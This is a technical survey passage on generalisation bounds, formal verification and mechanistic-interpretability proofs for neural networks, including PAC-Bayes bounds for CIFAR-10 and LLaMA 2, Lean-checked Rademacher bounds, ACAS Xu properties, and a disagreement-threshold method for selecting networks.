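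The following bounds are for CIFAR-10. All of them apply to an ordinary network, without noise or compression.

| Source | How the bound is obtained | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues | Compressed surrogate | 5.8% | 35.1% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Randomised surrogate (PAC-Bayes) | 5.8% | 28.1% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Surrogate trained on a random part of the data | 5.8% | 17.4% |
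| Göring and colleagues | Held-out parts and unlabelled images, ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Göring and colleagues | Held-out parts and unlabelled images, ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |

For comparison, Bazinet and colleagues calculated an older type of bound, based on the size of their network's parameters, and got about 4 × 10²¹ percent.

The tightest of these results rely on held-out data. In the 17.4% bound, the surrogate trains on a random subset of the labelled examples and is tested on the rest. The randomised surrogate also depends heavily on splitting the data. It first trained on 60% or 70% of the training images, and the divergence afterwards was only 1.6 nats. It had therefore learned almost everything before the PAC-Bayes calculation began, so the remaining images were close to an ordinary test set.

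The same is true of the 12.4% bound. Göring and colleagues could have measured each partly trained network's error directly on the held-out part, and that error would never have exceeded the sum of their first two rates. They used 10,000 test images without labels for the last step, but with the labels, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error to about 5.7%.

Their extra step is useful for diagnosis. In another experiment, they added a penalty that made a network represent images of the same class as differently as possible. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. This suggests that a network generalises better when it groups similar images together internally, and that we can't tell from training accuracy alone whether it does so.

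Bounds for networks trained from scratch are still weak on harder data. The best bound that Göring and colleagues obtained for such a network on CIFAR-100 was 44.6%, while the measured error was 19.4%.

### Bounds for language models

Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Bounds for these models usually limit the average loss per token, where the loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. A model that gave equal probability to 32,000 possible tokens would have a loss of about 15 bits per token, so a bound above that would be vacuous.

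*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained models. It treated whole documents as the independent examples. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so only extremely compressible models had useful bounds, and those models produced ungrammatical text.

In their 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues count tokens instead. Tokens in a document are not independent, but the proof doesn't require them to be. It uses the difference between the model's loss on each token and the expected loss given the text so far. This difference is zero on average whatever the earlier text was, so the proof can use Azuma's inequality where a proof for independent examples would use Hoeffding's.

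With so many tokens, the bound can be non-vacuous for much larger models. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square root in the weighted union bound is about 0.20, nearly the same as in the PAC-Bayes example with 60,000 images. The allowance is this square root times the range of possible losses. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds this way for LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

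These bounds apply to quantised models, which store each parameter in 2, 3 or 4 bits. The calculation also mixes a small share of random guessing into the model's predictions, because otherwise the loss could be infinite. The bounds limit the expected loss when the contexts in the sampled text stay the same and a new next token is drawn for each, so they do not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this expected loss is still informative, because many different tokens could follow most contexts. In their experiments with GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of it correlated closely with performance on other tasks. Because the loss measures how well a model predicts text, even a perfect bound on it would not show whether the model's answers are true.

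For a narrower task, Bazinet and colleagues obtained bounds without altering the model they wanted to certify. They trained GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller language model, to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. On a loss scale with a maximum of 0.18, DistilBERT had a measured loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower measured loss of 0.010 but a higher bound of 0.152.

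### Machine-checked bounds

An error in the proof of a bound would undermine every certificate calculated from it. A proof assistant, which is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, can reduce this risk. It accepts the proof of a theorem only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems.

In 2019, Bagnall and Stewart published a machine-checked bound, using the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), and applied it to small neural networks. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the bound for a finite class, proved using Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. Any network stored on a computer belongs to a finite class, so the theorem also applies to large networks. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, however, it would give the same useless limit of 1,360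 points.

Sonoda and colleagues used another proof assistant, Lean, to check a bound that also works for infinite classes. It depends on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. Let f(x) be the loss of a network on example x, with one such function for each network in the class. Give each of the n examples a random sign σ, either +1 or −1. The complexity is the average, over samples and signs, of the largest value in the class of

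|(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) / n|

The theorem assumes that every loss lies between −b and b. With probability at least 1 − exp(−nε²/2b²), average training loss and average population loss then differ by less than 2·complexity + ε for every function in the class.

The proof first compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample from the same distribution. Swapping an example in one with its counterpart in the other changes only the sign of their difference, so the proof can give each difference a random sign. This shows that the expected largest difference is at most twice the complexity. Replacing one training example can change the largest difference by at most 2b/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality it seldom rises far above its expected value.

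For linear functions whose inputs and weights are vectors of length at most 1, the complexity is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. A class of large neural networks may be able to fit every possible labelling of the training set. With losses of 0 and 1, its complexity is then at least 1/2, and the bound is vacuous.

Lean checks every step from the assumptions to the conclusion. Formalising the proof also required Sonoda and colleagues to state conditions that textbooks often leave out, such as those that ensure the largest difference over an infinite class has a well-defined probability. But Lean cannot check where the data came from. The formal theorem defines the training set as n independent draws from one distribution, so independence does not appear as a separate assumption. If the training examples are frames from a few video clips, the theorem is still true but does not apply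 to them.

Someone must also ensure that the labels are correct, that inputs in use follow the same distribution as the training data, and that the program calculated the training error properly. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn in *TorchLean* that the network in the proof may also differ from the one that runs, since converting a network to another format or changing its arithmetic can alter its behaviour.

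### The failure of uniform convergence

The finite-class and Rademacher bounds both rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to population error for every network in a class at the same time. This often fails for the class of all networks of a given design because the class is too large. It can fail even if the class includes only the networks that the training procedure is likely to produce.

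Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and a training procedure always produces a classifier that is wrong only at the mirror images of its training inputs, so that a training input of 0.3 causes an error at −0.3. A finite number of points has probability zero, so the population error is zero. The training error is also zero, so the procedure generalises perfectly. For any training set S, the mirrored set −S was just as likely to be drawn. The classifier trained on −S is wrong on every example in S, although its population error is also zero. A bound that covers both classifiers, and limits the difference between error on S and population error in either direction, must therefore allow for a difference of 100 percentage points.

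This example is artificial, but Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2019 that uniform convergence can also fail for a more standard method. According to Gastpar and colleagues, their theorem concerns a linear classifier trained by a form of gradient descent on normally distributed data, with too few examples to determine the classifier. No bound based on uniform convergence can be tight in this setting, even if it takes account of the training algorithm. The theorem doesn't settle whether another kind of proof could give a tighter bound.

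### Estimability

Gastpar and colleagues ask whether any formula could predict population error accurately from the training set and the trained network. They consider distributions for which some network in the class makes no errors. A class of networks is estimable to accuracy ε, with failure probability δ, if there is a function E such that

|E(h, S) − R(h)| < ε

with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set S. Here h is the network that a training algorithm produces from S, and the same E must work for every algorithm and every distribution under consideration. If a class is not estimable, then no bound that depends only on h and S can be close to the true error in all these cases.

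Under the theorem, no estimator can guarantee an estimate much closer than 12.5 percentage points to the true value when the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way and the training set contains at most d/2 examples.

The proof compares two situations. In both, the correct labelling of the d inputs is completely random, and the training set reveals half of the labels. In the first situation, the algorithm happens to favour the correct labelling and outputs it, so its error is zero. In the second, the algorithm outputs a random labelling that agrees with the training set. This labelling is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so the population error is about 25%. The training set and the trained network look the same in both situations, so E must give the same estimate in both, and that estimate must be off by at least about 12.5 points in one of them.

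Researchers know which training algorithm they used, so Gastpar and colleagues prove a second result in which the estimator also receives a complete description of the algorithm. They assume an overparameterised setting, meaning that there are too few examples for any algorithm to learn every labelling in the class. An algorithm can then do well on some labellings only by favouring them. If it does not favour the true labelling, it may still fit the training set perfectly and fail on new inputs. The training set may not show whether the algorithm favours the true labelling.

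A parity function, for example, checks whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Any two parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. With fewer examples than bits, several of them fit the training data, so an algorithm that favours some of them has an error of 0% if it picks the right one and 50% if it doesn't. For a natural family of such algorithms, Gastpar and colleagues show that any estimator of this error will be off by at least 25 points in at least 14% of cases for some labelling. In a version with 11 possible labels, it will be off by about 45 points or more at least 40% of the time, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

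These theorems do not contradict the bounds for MNIST, because a bound can be valid everywhere and fairly tight on handwritten digits as long as it is loose elsewhere. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover, and about whether it is reasonable to require a bound to be tight in every setting. Few people need a bound that is tight for randomly labelled photographs, but a bound that is tight for photographs with real labels must use some fact that distinguishes them from the random case.

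One possibility is an explicit assumption about the data distribution, for example that similar images usually have the same label. Another is an assumption about the algorithm that rules out the kind of learning in the second theorem. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that researchers state such assumptions whenever they propose a bound for overparameterised networks. However, the training set may not be enough to check assumptions about the data.

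Held-out data avoids this difficulty. In the proof, the network with no errors and the one with 25% errors look identical on the training set, but a few dozen labelled examples from outside it would normally distinguish them. This is why the recent bounds for CIFAR-10 can be much tighter than those that use only the training set, but they apply only to the distribution that supplied the held-out examples. For a classifier built on DINOv2, a pretrained image model, Göring and colleagues certify an error of at most 23.1% on ImageNet. Their bound is 43.0% on the newer ImageNet test set collected by Recht and colleagues, and obtaining it required labelled images from that set.

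## What a formal check proves about inputs nobody has tested

An UNSAT answer proves that the property holds at every point of the input region A, including points nobody has tested. Unlike the guarantees in the last two sections, this proof does not depend on a distribution, so it still holds if the distribution of inputs within A changes or an opponent chooses them.

If the property is correctness, this is a very strong form of generalisation. Let S(x) be the set of acceptable outputs for an input x, and suppose a verifier proves that N(x) is in S(x) for every x in A. Then for every distribution D,

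Pr[N(x) is not acceptable] ≤ Pr[x is outside A], with x drawn from D

This limit involves no sample and no confidence level. Anyone who relies on it for a network in use has to accept these premises:

- The verifier's answer is right, and the network it analysed is the one that runs.
- The inputs in use lie inside A.
- S gives the right answer throughout A.

Bugs and rounding can make a verifier's answer wrong, but engineers know how to look for them. A program can often check whether an input lies in A, for example by comparing each sensor reading with its permitted range. S is the main difficulty, because a verifier needs it as a formula and nobody has one for most tasks that networks learn from examples. *Science of Safe AI* notes that verification often cannot deal with semantic properties, because they typically have no analytical form. For example, people can judge whether almost any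 photograph contains a pedestrian, but nobody can write a formula over pixel values that matches their judgement.

### When the right answer is a formula

Suppose developers train a network to add the first two of ten numbers, using examples in which every number lies between −10 and 10. The right answer is x1 + x2 everywhere, so they can ask about a much larger region:

Is there an x in [−1000, 1000]¹⁰ with |N(x) − (x1 + x2)| ≥ ε?

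The sum is linear, so the difference between a ReLU network's output and the true sum is piecewise linear, and an ordinary verifier can handle it. Bounding the absolute value of that difference takes two queries, one for outputs that are too high and one for outputs that are too low. If both return UNSAT with ε = 0.1, the network's output is within 0.1 of the true sum for every input in the region, even though the training examples came from only one part in 10²⁰ of it.

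A network can also be perfect on its training range and wrong elsewhere. Take

N(x) = x1 + x2 + ReLU(x3 + x4 + … + x10 − 7,900)

The last term is zero unless the eight irrelevant inputs are all close to 1,000. This is true in only about one part in 10¹⁵ of the region, so random tests would almost never reveal the fault. A complete verifier would return SAT with a counterexample, such as a point where all eight equal 1,000 and the output is too high by 100. The fault will almost never matter if the inputs in use are spread evenly over the region, but it could cause errors every week if they come from sensors that all read 1,000 when they overload.

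Tasks like adding two numbers don't require a neural network, but they are useful for finding out how much a proof can establish when the specification is complete.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

The most detailed work of this kind is on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence, using a mechanism called attention to weight each item. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) trained 151 single-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

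There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so one can run a network on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%. This is a complete proof because it tests every input rather than a sample. In Filan (2025), *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a podcast interview, Gross said the run takes a minute or a minute and a half. But each further number in the sequence multiplies the work by 64, and he expected twenty numbers to take roughly as much computing as training GPT-4.

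Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. Each consists of a program and a theorem. The program calculates a number from the network's parameters. The theorem, which they proved by hand, is that for any parameters this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. A mistaken idea about how the network works can therefore weaken the bound but can't make it false. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the program, and did not count the work of finding the proof.

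They designed the programs using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's parameters carry out a computation. They found that their networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4 on average, so the largest number usually receives most of the attention.

This structure reduces the number of cases the program needs to consider from 16.8 million sequences to roughly 64³ combinations, about 262,000. Gross and colleagues proved that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on all the simpler sequences that have the same largest number and the same last number, and contain at most one other value from the original. The program also saves work by calculating parts of the network once and reusing the results.

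The table gives average results over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of up to three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers, with worst-case assumptions about the rest | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one of the methods for limiting those assumptions | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Check pairs and approximate one part of the network, with a careful error estimate | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
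| The same approximation with a cruder error estimate | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more, even though the networks have not changed. This is because when the program replaces part of a network with a simpler approximation, it has to assume that the resulting errors combine in the worst possible way.

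Gross and colleagues consider the difficulty of bounding combined approximation errors the main obstacle to larger proofs. In one case, they approximated the product of several matrices with only a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the bound useless. These errors seem to cancel in practice, but there may be no short explanation of why they do.

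In the interview, Gross compared the problem to checking random vectors in a space with many dimensions. Any two of them are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular, but proving this for a particular set requires comparing every pair, unless someone chose the vectors systematically. He was advising projects that retrain networks to suppress such noise and so make proofs easier.

The proofs have an advantage over a test score when the input distribution changes. They divide the inputs into cases, find the worst result in each case, and average those results, weighted by the probability of each case. For a new distribution over the same inputs, only the probabilities need to change, though Gross warned that the new bound might be much worse.

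### Larger groups, harder layers and language models

Researchers later tried the method on other small networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained networks to combine two permutations of five objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. Their program builds an idealised version of the network from an explanation of how it works. For each pair, it then calculates how much higher the right answer scores than the next-best answer in the idealised version, and whether the real network could differ by enough to eliminate that margin.

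This ran only three times faster than checking every pair, and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The attempt also tested two conflicting accounts of how such networks work, both from earlier studies. Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful bound from either account alone.

ReLU layers are harder to summarise than the attention mechanism in the first study. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They found that the neurons in the ReLU layer together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. The standard error bound for such an approximation therefore limits how far the layer's output can be from its ideal value. Computing this limit takes time proportional to the number of parameters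 and does not require checking every pair of inputs. However, it applies only to this layer and does not bound the accuracy of the whole network.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends the idea to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes short children's stories. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers of the model as a combination of a few features. The paper gives a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof, so researchers don't have to design a new proof by hand for each model.

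The recipe works best if one feature accounts for most of the input to each neuron, since the contributions of the other features count as error in the proof. In an ordinary crosscoder, the leading feature accounted for about 30% of the input. An extra penalty during training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder reproduced the model's activity almost as well as before, but the remaining errors were too large. The paper reports non-vacuous bounds for single layers but none for the full model, and describes the procedure as not yet practical for large models.

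Even a tight proof from this recipe would not settle whether the model generalises, because it would only bound the model's loss on a fixed collection of text. When the input is four whole numbers, the collection can include every possible input, because a formula gives all the answers. For stories, the model's predictions can only be compared with text that people have already written.

A verifier can also check an explanation without any correct answers. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for a certain behaviour. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, and check whether the two outputs ever differ by more than a set tolerance within a region of inputs. An UNSAT result proves that the circuit is faithful to the network in that region. In their experiments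 on image classifiers, circuits chosen by sampling could stop matching the full network after extremely small changes to the input. A faithful circuit also reproduces the network's mistakes, so this check supports claims about how the network works, but not about whether its outputs are correct.

### Partial specifications

For many practical tasks, people can state a condition that every right answer must satisfy, even though they can't specify the right answer itself. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their verifier on neural networks developed for this system. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are to turn weakly left, strongly left, weakly right or strongly right, or to do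 nothing because there is no conflict, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

One of their properties is that the network must not advise the pilot or autopilot to do nothing when another aircraft is almost directly ahead and approaching. The precondition is a box that includes distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and ranges for the other inputs. The postcondition is that "do nothing" has the lowest score. UNSAT therefore proves the property for every combination of distance, angle and speed in the box, including those nobody has simulated.

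This guarantee covers untested inputs, but it is limited. A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy the property, even though it should sometimes advise turning right. The property also doesn't cover an aircraft 2,000 feet away. Checking more properties would exclude more mistakes, but the network could still give bad advice wherever those properties allow several answers.

ACAS Xu was unusual in having a fuller standard for checking its networks. They were meant to replace a table of precalculated scores that took up more than two gigabytes, so engineers can compare a network with that table. However, a network that matched the table perfectly would also reproduce any errors in it.

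Properties like these can be specified because the inputs are physical quantities. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe the ACAS Xu properties as functional specifications over physical variables, in contrast to the robustness checks used for image classifiers. If the network received a camera image instead of a distance and an angle, even the precondition "another aircraft is directly ahead" could not be written as a formula.

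Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 verification competition included several other partial specifications. Some networks estimate how many records a database query will return, and the estimate has to rise when the input does. A network whose estimates were always half the true number would pass this check. Other networks predict how to run an electricity grid. A verifier can check that the power entering and leaving each point of the grid balances, and that lines, generators and voltages stay within their limits, all to within a tolerance. This check doesn't require the best solution, but it also doesn't show whether the network's solution is close to it.

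Another set of queries uses a network as the standard of correctness. A generator produces road images with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks whether the estimate can fall outside a narrow range around the requested distance. If the generator draws every vehicle too far away and the second network underestimates the distance by the same amount, the result will still be UNSAT. Like this check, comparing separately trained networks needs no list of correct answers but may miss mistakes the networks share.

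### Small regions around labelled images

For image classifiers, the usual specification is local robustness, which requires the network to give every input within ε of an image that image's label. This fully specifies the correct output, but only in a tiny region around each image.

The assumption about the label is usually reasonable. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images of different classes are, using the same distance as the robustness queries. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54/255. Researchers commonly use an ε of 0.031, or 8/255, for CIFAR-10. The regions around differently labelled images therefore don't overlap, and there is no sign that the labels contradict each other.

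But the same measurement shows how much lies outside the regions. With ε = 8/255, the regions around those two closest images cover about 30% of the straight line between them. With ε = 2/255, the value in the competition results described earlier, they cover about 7%. The network must change its answer somewhere along the line, and the robustness proofs don't show whether it does so in the right place.

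Yang and colleagues measured distances between classes, so their figures don't give the share of new images that fall near a training image of the same class. That share is probably extremely small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with ε = 2/255 a new image has to match a training image to within two levels out of 256 in every value. Moving the camera slightly would usually change the values along the edges of objects by much more than that. New photographs, apart from near-duplicates, will therefore almost always fall outside every region that a verifier has checked.

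*Science of Safe AI* makes the related criticism that robustness research on images often considers only small changes of this mathematical form. In practice, rain, fog or people altering the scene can change thousands of pixels by large amounts without changing the correct label.

### Why certified accuracy is still an estimate

If the verifier works correctly, each proof behind a certified accuracy is exact, but it covers only the region around one image. A claim about other images relies on the test images being a representative sample, just as ordinary test accuracy does.

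The CIFAR-10 classifier CNN-7 has a certified accuracy of 66.04% on the test set. By the one-sided Hoeffding inequality, its certified accuracy on D is at least 64.8% with 95% confidence, under the same conditions as for any other test set. Random testing could not have given this lower bound on robust accuracy, because it can't check every perturbation of even one image.

The limit adds nothing to what the test set already shows about unperturbed images, because certified accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images. The same calculation applied to CNN-7's ordinary test accuracy of 83.54% shows that the network classifies at least 82.3% of unperturbed images correctly.

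Running the verifier on each new image as it arrives could establish only that the network gives the same answer for all nearby images, because a new image has no label. A network that classifies every image as a cat would pass every such check but be right only about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.

### Adding a verified region to a statistical bound

A statistical estimate should be able to use a verifier's proof that a network is right throughout some region. In *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, Walker and Lomuscio (2024) work out how this could be done for a network fixed before testing. They assume that the network makes no errors in a region Δ, chosen without reference to the test set, and that p, the probability that an input from D falls in Δ, is known.

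Let R be the population error and R̂ the measured error on m independent test inputs. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √(½ · ln((1 − p + √((1 − p)² + 4ap)) / 2a)), where a = δ^(1/m)

When p is zero, the formula reduces to the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. With 100 test inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is then 12.2 percentage points. If the verified region contains 21% of the distribution, the margin falls to 11.1 points. If the region contains the whole distribution, the network cannot err, but the formula still gives a margin of 8.7 points. Walker and Lomuscio acknowledge that the formula is not optimal in this case. They also give a tighter bound, but it has to be solved numerically.

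The paper overstates the benefit. It lists the values of p needed to reduce the margin by various amounts, including 0.21 to halve it, but these values are the same as those in another of its tables, which concerns the probability that the original bound fails. With a measured error of 5%, a p of 0.21 does cut that probability from 5% to about 2.5%, but either version of the new bound reduces the margin by only about a tenth. The paper also overstates verification's advantage over ordinary testing. It states that halving the margin by testing alone would take 4,300% more test inputs, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 300% more.

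The proof also has a gap. It uses R, the error rate over the whole distribution, as the error rate outside Δ. Since there are no errors inside Δ, the rate outside is higher, R/(1 − p), and the step can fail if that rate is high.

A simpler calculation avoids this problem by estimating the error rate among only the test inputs outside Δ and multiplying it by 1 − p. This works because only inputs outside Δ can cause errors. If the share of test inputs outside Δ matches its expected value, the margin is the ordinary one multiplied by √(1 − p). With p at 21%, the margin falls from 12.2 to 10.9 points. Halving it requires a verified region that contains 75% of the distribution.

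That is far more than robustness checks on images can provide. Since p is unknown, Walker and Lomuscio suggest estimating it by counting how many fresh inputs fall in the verified region. They then use a lower confidence limit for p and allow for the chance that this limit is wrong. If none of the fresh inputs falls in the region, the lower limit is zero and the verification has no effect on the bound. They did not try the method on a trained network, and they left it to future work to determine how to apply it.

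The method is more promising where a verifier can cover most of the inputs that occur in use, as it might for a controller with a few sensor readings. If the specification is only partial, R has to be the rate at which the network violates it rather than the rate at which the network gives wrong answers.

### Weighting local checks by expected use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start from the way a system will be used. Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs in use its operational profile. The method divides the input space into small cells and estimates two numbers for each: the probability w that an input in use falls in the cell, and the fraction λ of inputs in the cell that the network gets wrong. The probability of failure on a random input is then approximately

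w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … , summed over all cells

Suppose 90% of inputs fall in cells where the network gets 0.1% of inputs wrong, and the other 10% fall in cells where it gets 5% wrong. The overall failure rate is 0.09% + 0.5%, or 0.59%. Most of the failures come from the less common inputs, so further checks and training should focus on those.

Dong and colleagues check each cell by sampling. A formal proof that the network is right throughout a cell would instead set that cell's λ to zero. Both methods need a correct label for each cell. Dong and colleagues rely on the separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured, and make the cells small enough that all the inputs in a cell should share one label. Most cells that small will contain no labelled example, so their labels have to come from another source.

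The number of cells is another problem. Dividing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image into just two ranges would produce 2³⁰⁷² cells. For images, the assessor therefore has to check a sample of cells and estimate the rest, and has to estimate the operational profile from data. The result sensibly combines local and statistical evidence, but it is an estimate, and the old weights would be wrong if the operational profile changed.

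### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency describes the evidence developers should provide in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper without the force of a regulation. It uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence that a trained model will work as intended. Under this guidance, applicants should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds for the model and then verify them with test data. Stability and robustness are separate objectives, and formal methods are one possible way to support them.

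A set of queries from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, shows how such evidence might look. Kaulen and colleagues describe three networks that use sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Collins proposed three types of property for them:

- Robustness: the estimate should not change too much when between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%.
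- Monotonicity: the estimate should move in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
- If-then ranges: when the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate should lie in an expected range.

The robustness and monotonicity queries apply around points that a script picks at random from a test dataset, so a pass rate over many points is again a statistical estimate. The if-then properties come closest to specifying the right answer, because engineers can choose the ranges from what they know about wear, but UNSAT proves only that the network's estimate is within the expected range. If that range is 500 to 1,000 flying hours and the component will fail after 600, an estimate of 900 satisfies the property. Only data from components that have worn out can show how often the network makes such an error.

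## Measuring how far two networks disagree over a whole input region

A verifier can be useful even when nobody can specify the correct outputs. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) proposed training several networks for the same task and using a verifier to find how far apart their outputs can be anywhere in an input region. They keep the networks that stay closest to the others and discard the rest. The extended 2024 paper by Amir and colleagues gives more detail on the verifier queries and how to measure the distance between outputs.

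The method needs no labels for the new region. In their place it relies on an assumption about how networks fail.

### The Karenina hypothesis

D'Amour and colleagues found with their 50 image classifiers that networks differing only in random seed can do equally well on the usual test set but behave differently on other inputs.

Amir and colleagues assume that there are many ways to produce a wrong output, while correct outputs are likely to be similar. So if several independently trained networks agree on a new input, their answer is probably good. They call this the Karenina hypothesis, after the opening line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, in which happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

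The idea is plausible if networks err independently. For example, if wrong outputs were spread evenly between 0 and 100, two wrong networks would come within 1 of each other only about 2% of the time. But networks with the same design and training data may err for the same reason, and their wrong outputs could then be close much more often.

### The pairwise disagreement threshold

A distance function d takes two outputs and returns a number that is zero or more. For networks with a single numerical output, the usual choice is |N₁(x) − N₂(x)|. The pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT) of two networks over an input region A is the largest distance between their outputs on the same input:

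PDT(N₁, N₂) = the smallest α such that d(N₁(x), N₂(x)) ≤ α for every x in A

The PDT doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so a very rare input can determine it. The faulty adding network described earlier has a PDT of 100 with a perfect adder, although the two agree almost everywhere in the region.

If two outputs are α apart and only one answer is right, at least one of the outputs must be at least α/2 from that answer. A large PDT therefore proves that at least one of the networks errs by at least half the PDT somewhere in the region, though it does not show which. A small PDT proves only that the outputs are close, and both could be wrong by the same amount.

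### Computing it with a verifier

To compute a PDT, Amir and colleagues combine the two networks into one that takes a single input x and outputs both N₁(x) and N₂(x). The layers of the two networks run side by side, with no connections between them. Hadad and colleagues join a circuit to its full network in a similar way.

The precondition P restricts each input to its range in A. The postcondition Q is that the outputs differ by at least α. Checking this for a single numerical output again takes two queries, one for each direction of the difference. The PDT is at least α if either query returns SAT, and less than α if both return UNSAT.

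A binary search then narrows down the PDT. The user supplies an upper limit M, and the search tests the midpoint of the remaining interval at each step. Take ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) on the region from −2 to 2, with M = 5:

| α tested | Answer | The PDT lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | UNSAT | 0 and 2.5 |
| 1.25 | SAT | 1.25 and 2.5 |
| 1.875 | SAT | 1.875 and 2.5 |
| 2.1875 | UNSAT | 1.875 and 2.1875 |

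The true value is 2, which the networks reach at x = 2. Finding a PDT to within ε takes about log₂(M/ε) steps. Amir and colleagues used values of ε from 0.5 to 20, with 20 for networks that add numbers as large as 1,000. M must be at least as large as the true PDT; otherwise every answer is SAT and the search ends at M.

Sampling inputs would take less computation, but it can miss the largest difference, so it gives only a lower limit on the PDT. A complete verifier gives an upper limit too. But the joined network has twice as many ReLUs as a single network, which squares the worst-case number of cases for branch and bound. Aurora, an internet congestion controller that Amir and colleagues tested, has 48 ReLUs in its hidden layers. A pair of them has 96, so the worst case rises from 2⁴⁸ to 2⁹⁶ cases.

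### When the sign of an output decides the action

The numerical distance between two networks' outputs can be misleading when the networks are controllers. In Cartpole, a standard test problem, a network balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The sign of its output sets the direction of the push, and the size sets the strength. Outputs of 0.1 and −0.1 are close together, but they push the cart in opposite directions, and if the cart is at the edge of its platform, one of them may push it off.

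Amir and colleagues therefore use a conditional distance for Cartpole and for Mountain Car, in which a network drives a car out of a valley. They find the largest difference between the two networks' outputs over inputs where both outputs are zero or positive, then over inputs where both are zero or negative, and take the smaller of the two results.

As published, this definition leaves out the disagreements that motivated it, because an input on which one network pushes left and the other pushes right meets neither condition. For example, the functions x and −x on the region from −1 to 1 give opposite pushes at every input except zero, yet their conditional distance is 0. The definition also takes the smaller result, so two networks that match whenever both push left have a distance of 0, however much they differ when both push right.

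If the code follows the printed definition, a low conditional distance shows only that, for at least one direction, the two networks push with similar strength on inputs where both choose that direction. It would be more direct to check whether any input gives both N₁(x) ≥ α and N₂(x) ≤ −α. The same verifiers could handle this query because both conditions are linear.

### Selecting networks

The disagreement score of a network is its average PDT with the other networks in the pool. For a pool of k networks,

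score(Nᵢ) = (1 / (k − 1)) · Σ PDT(Nᵢ, Nⱼ), summed over every j other than i

The selection procedure works as follows:

1. Train networks that differ only in their random seed, and keep k that perform well on the training distribution.
2. Use the verifier to compute the PDT of every pair.
3. Calculate each network's disagreement score.
4. Remove the 25% of networks with the highest scores.
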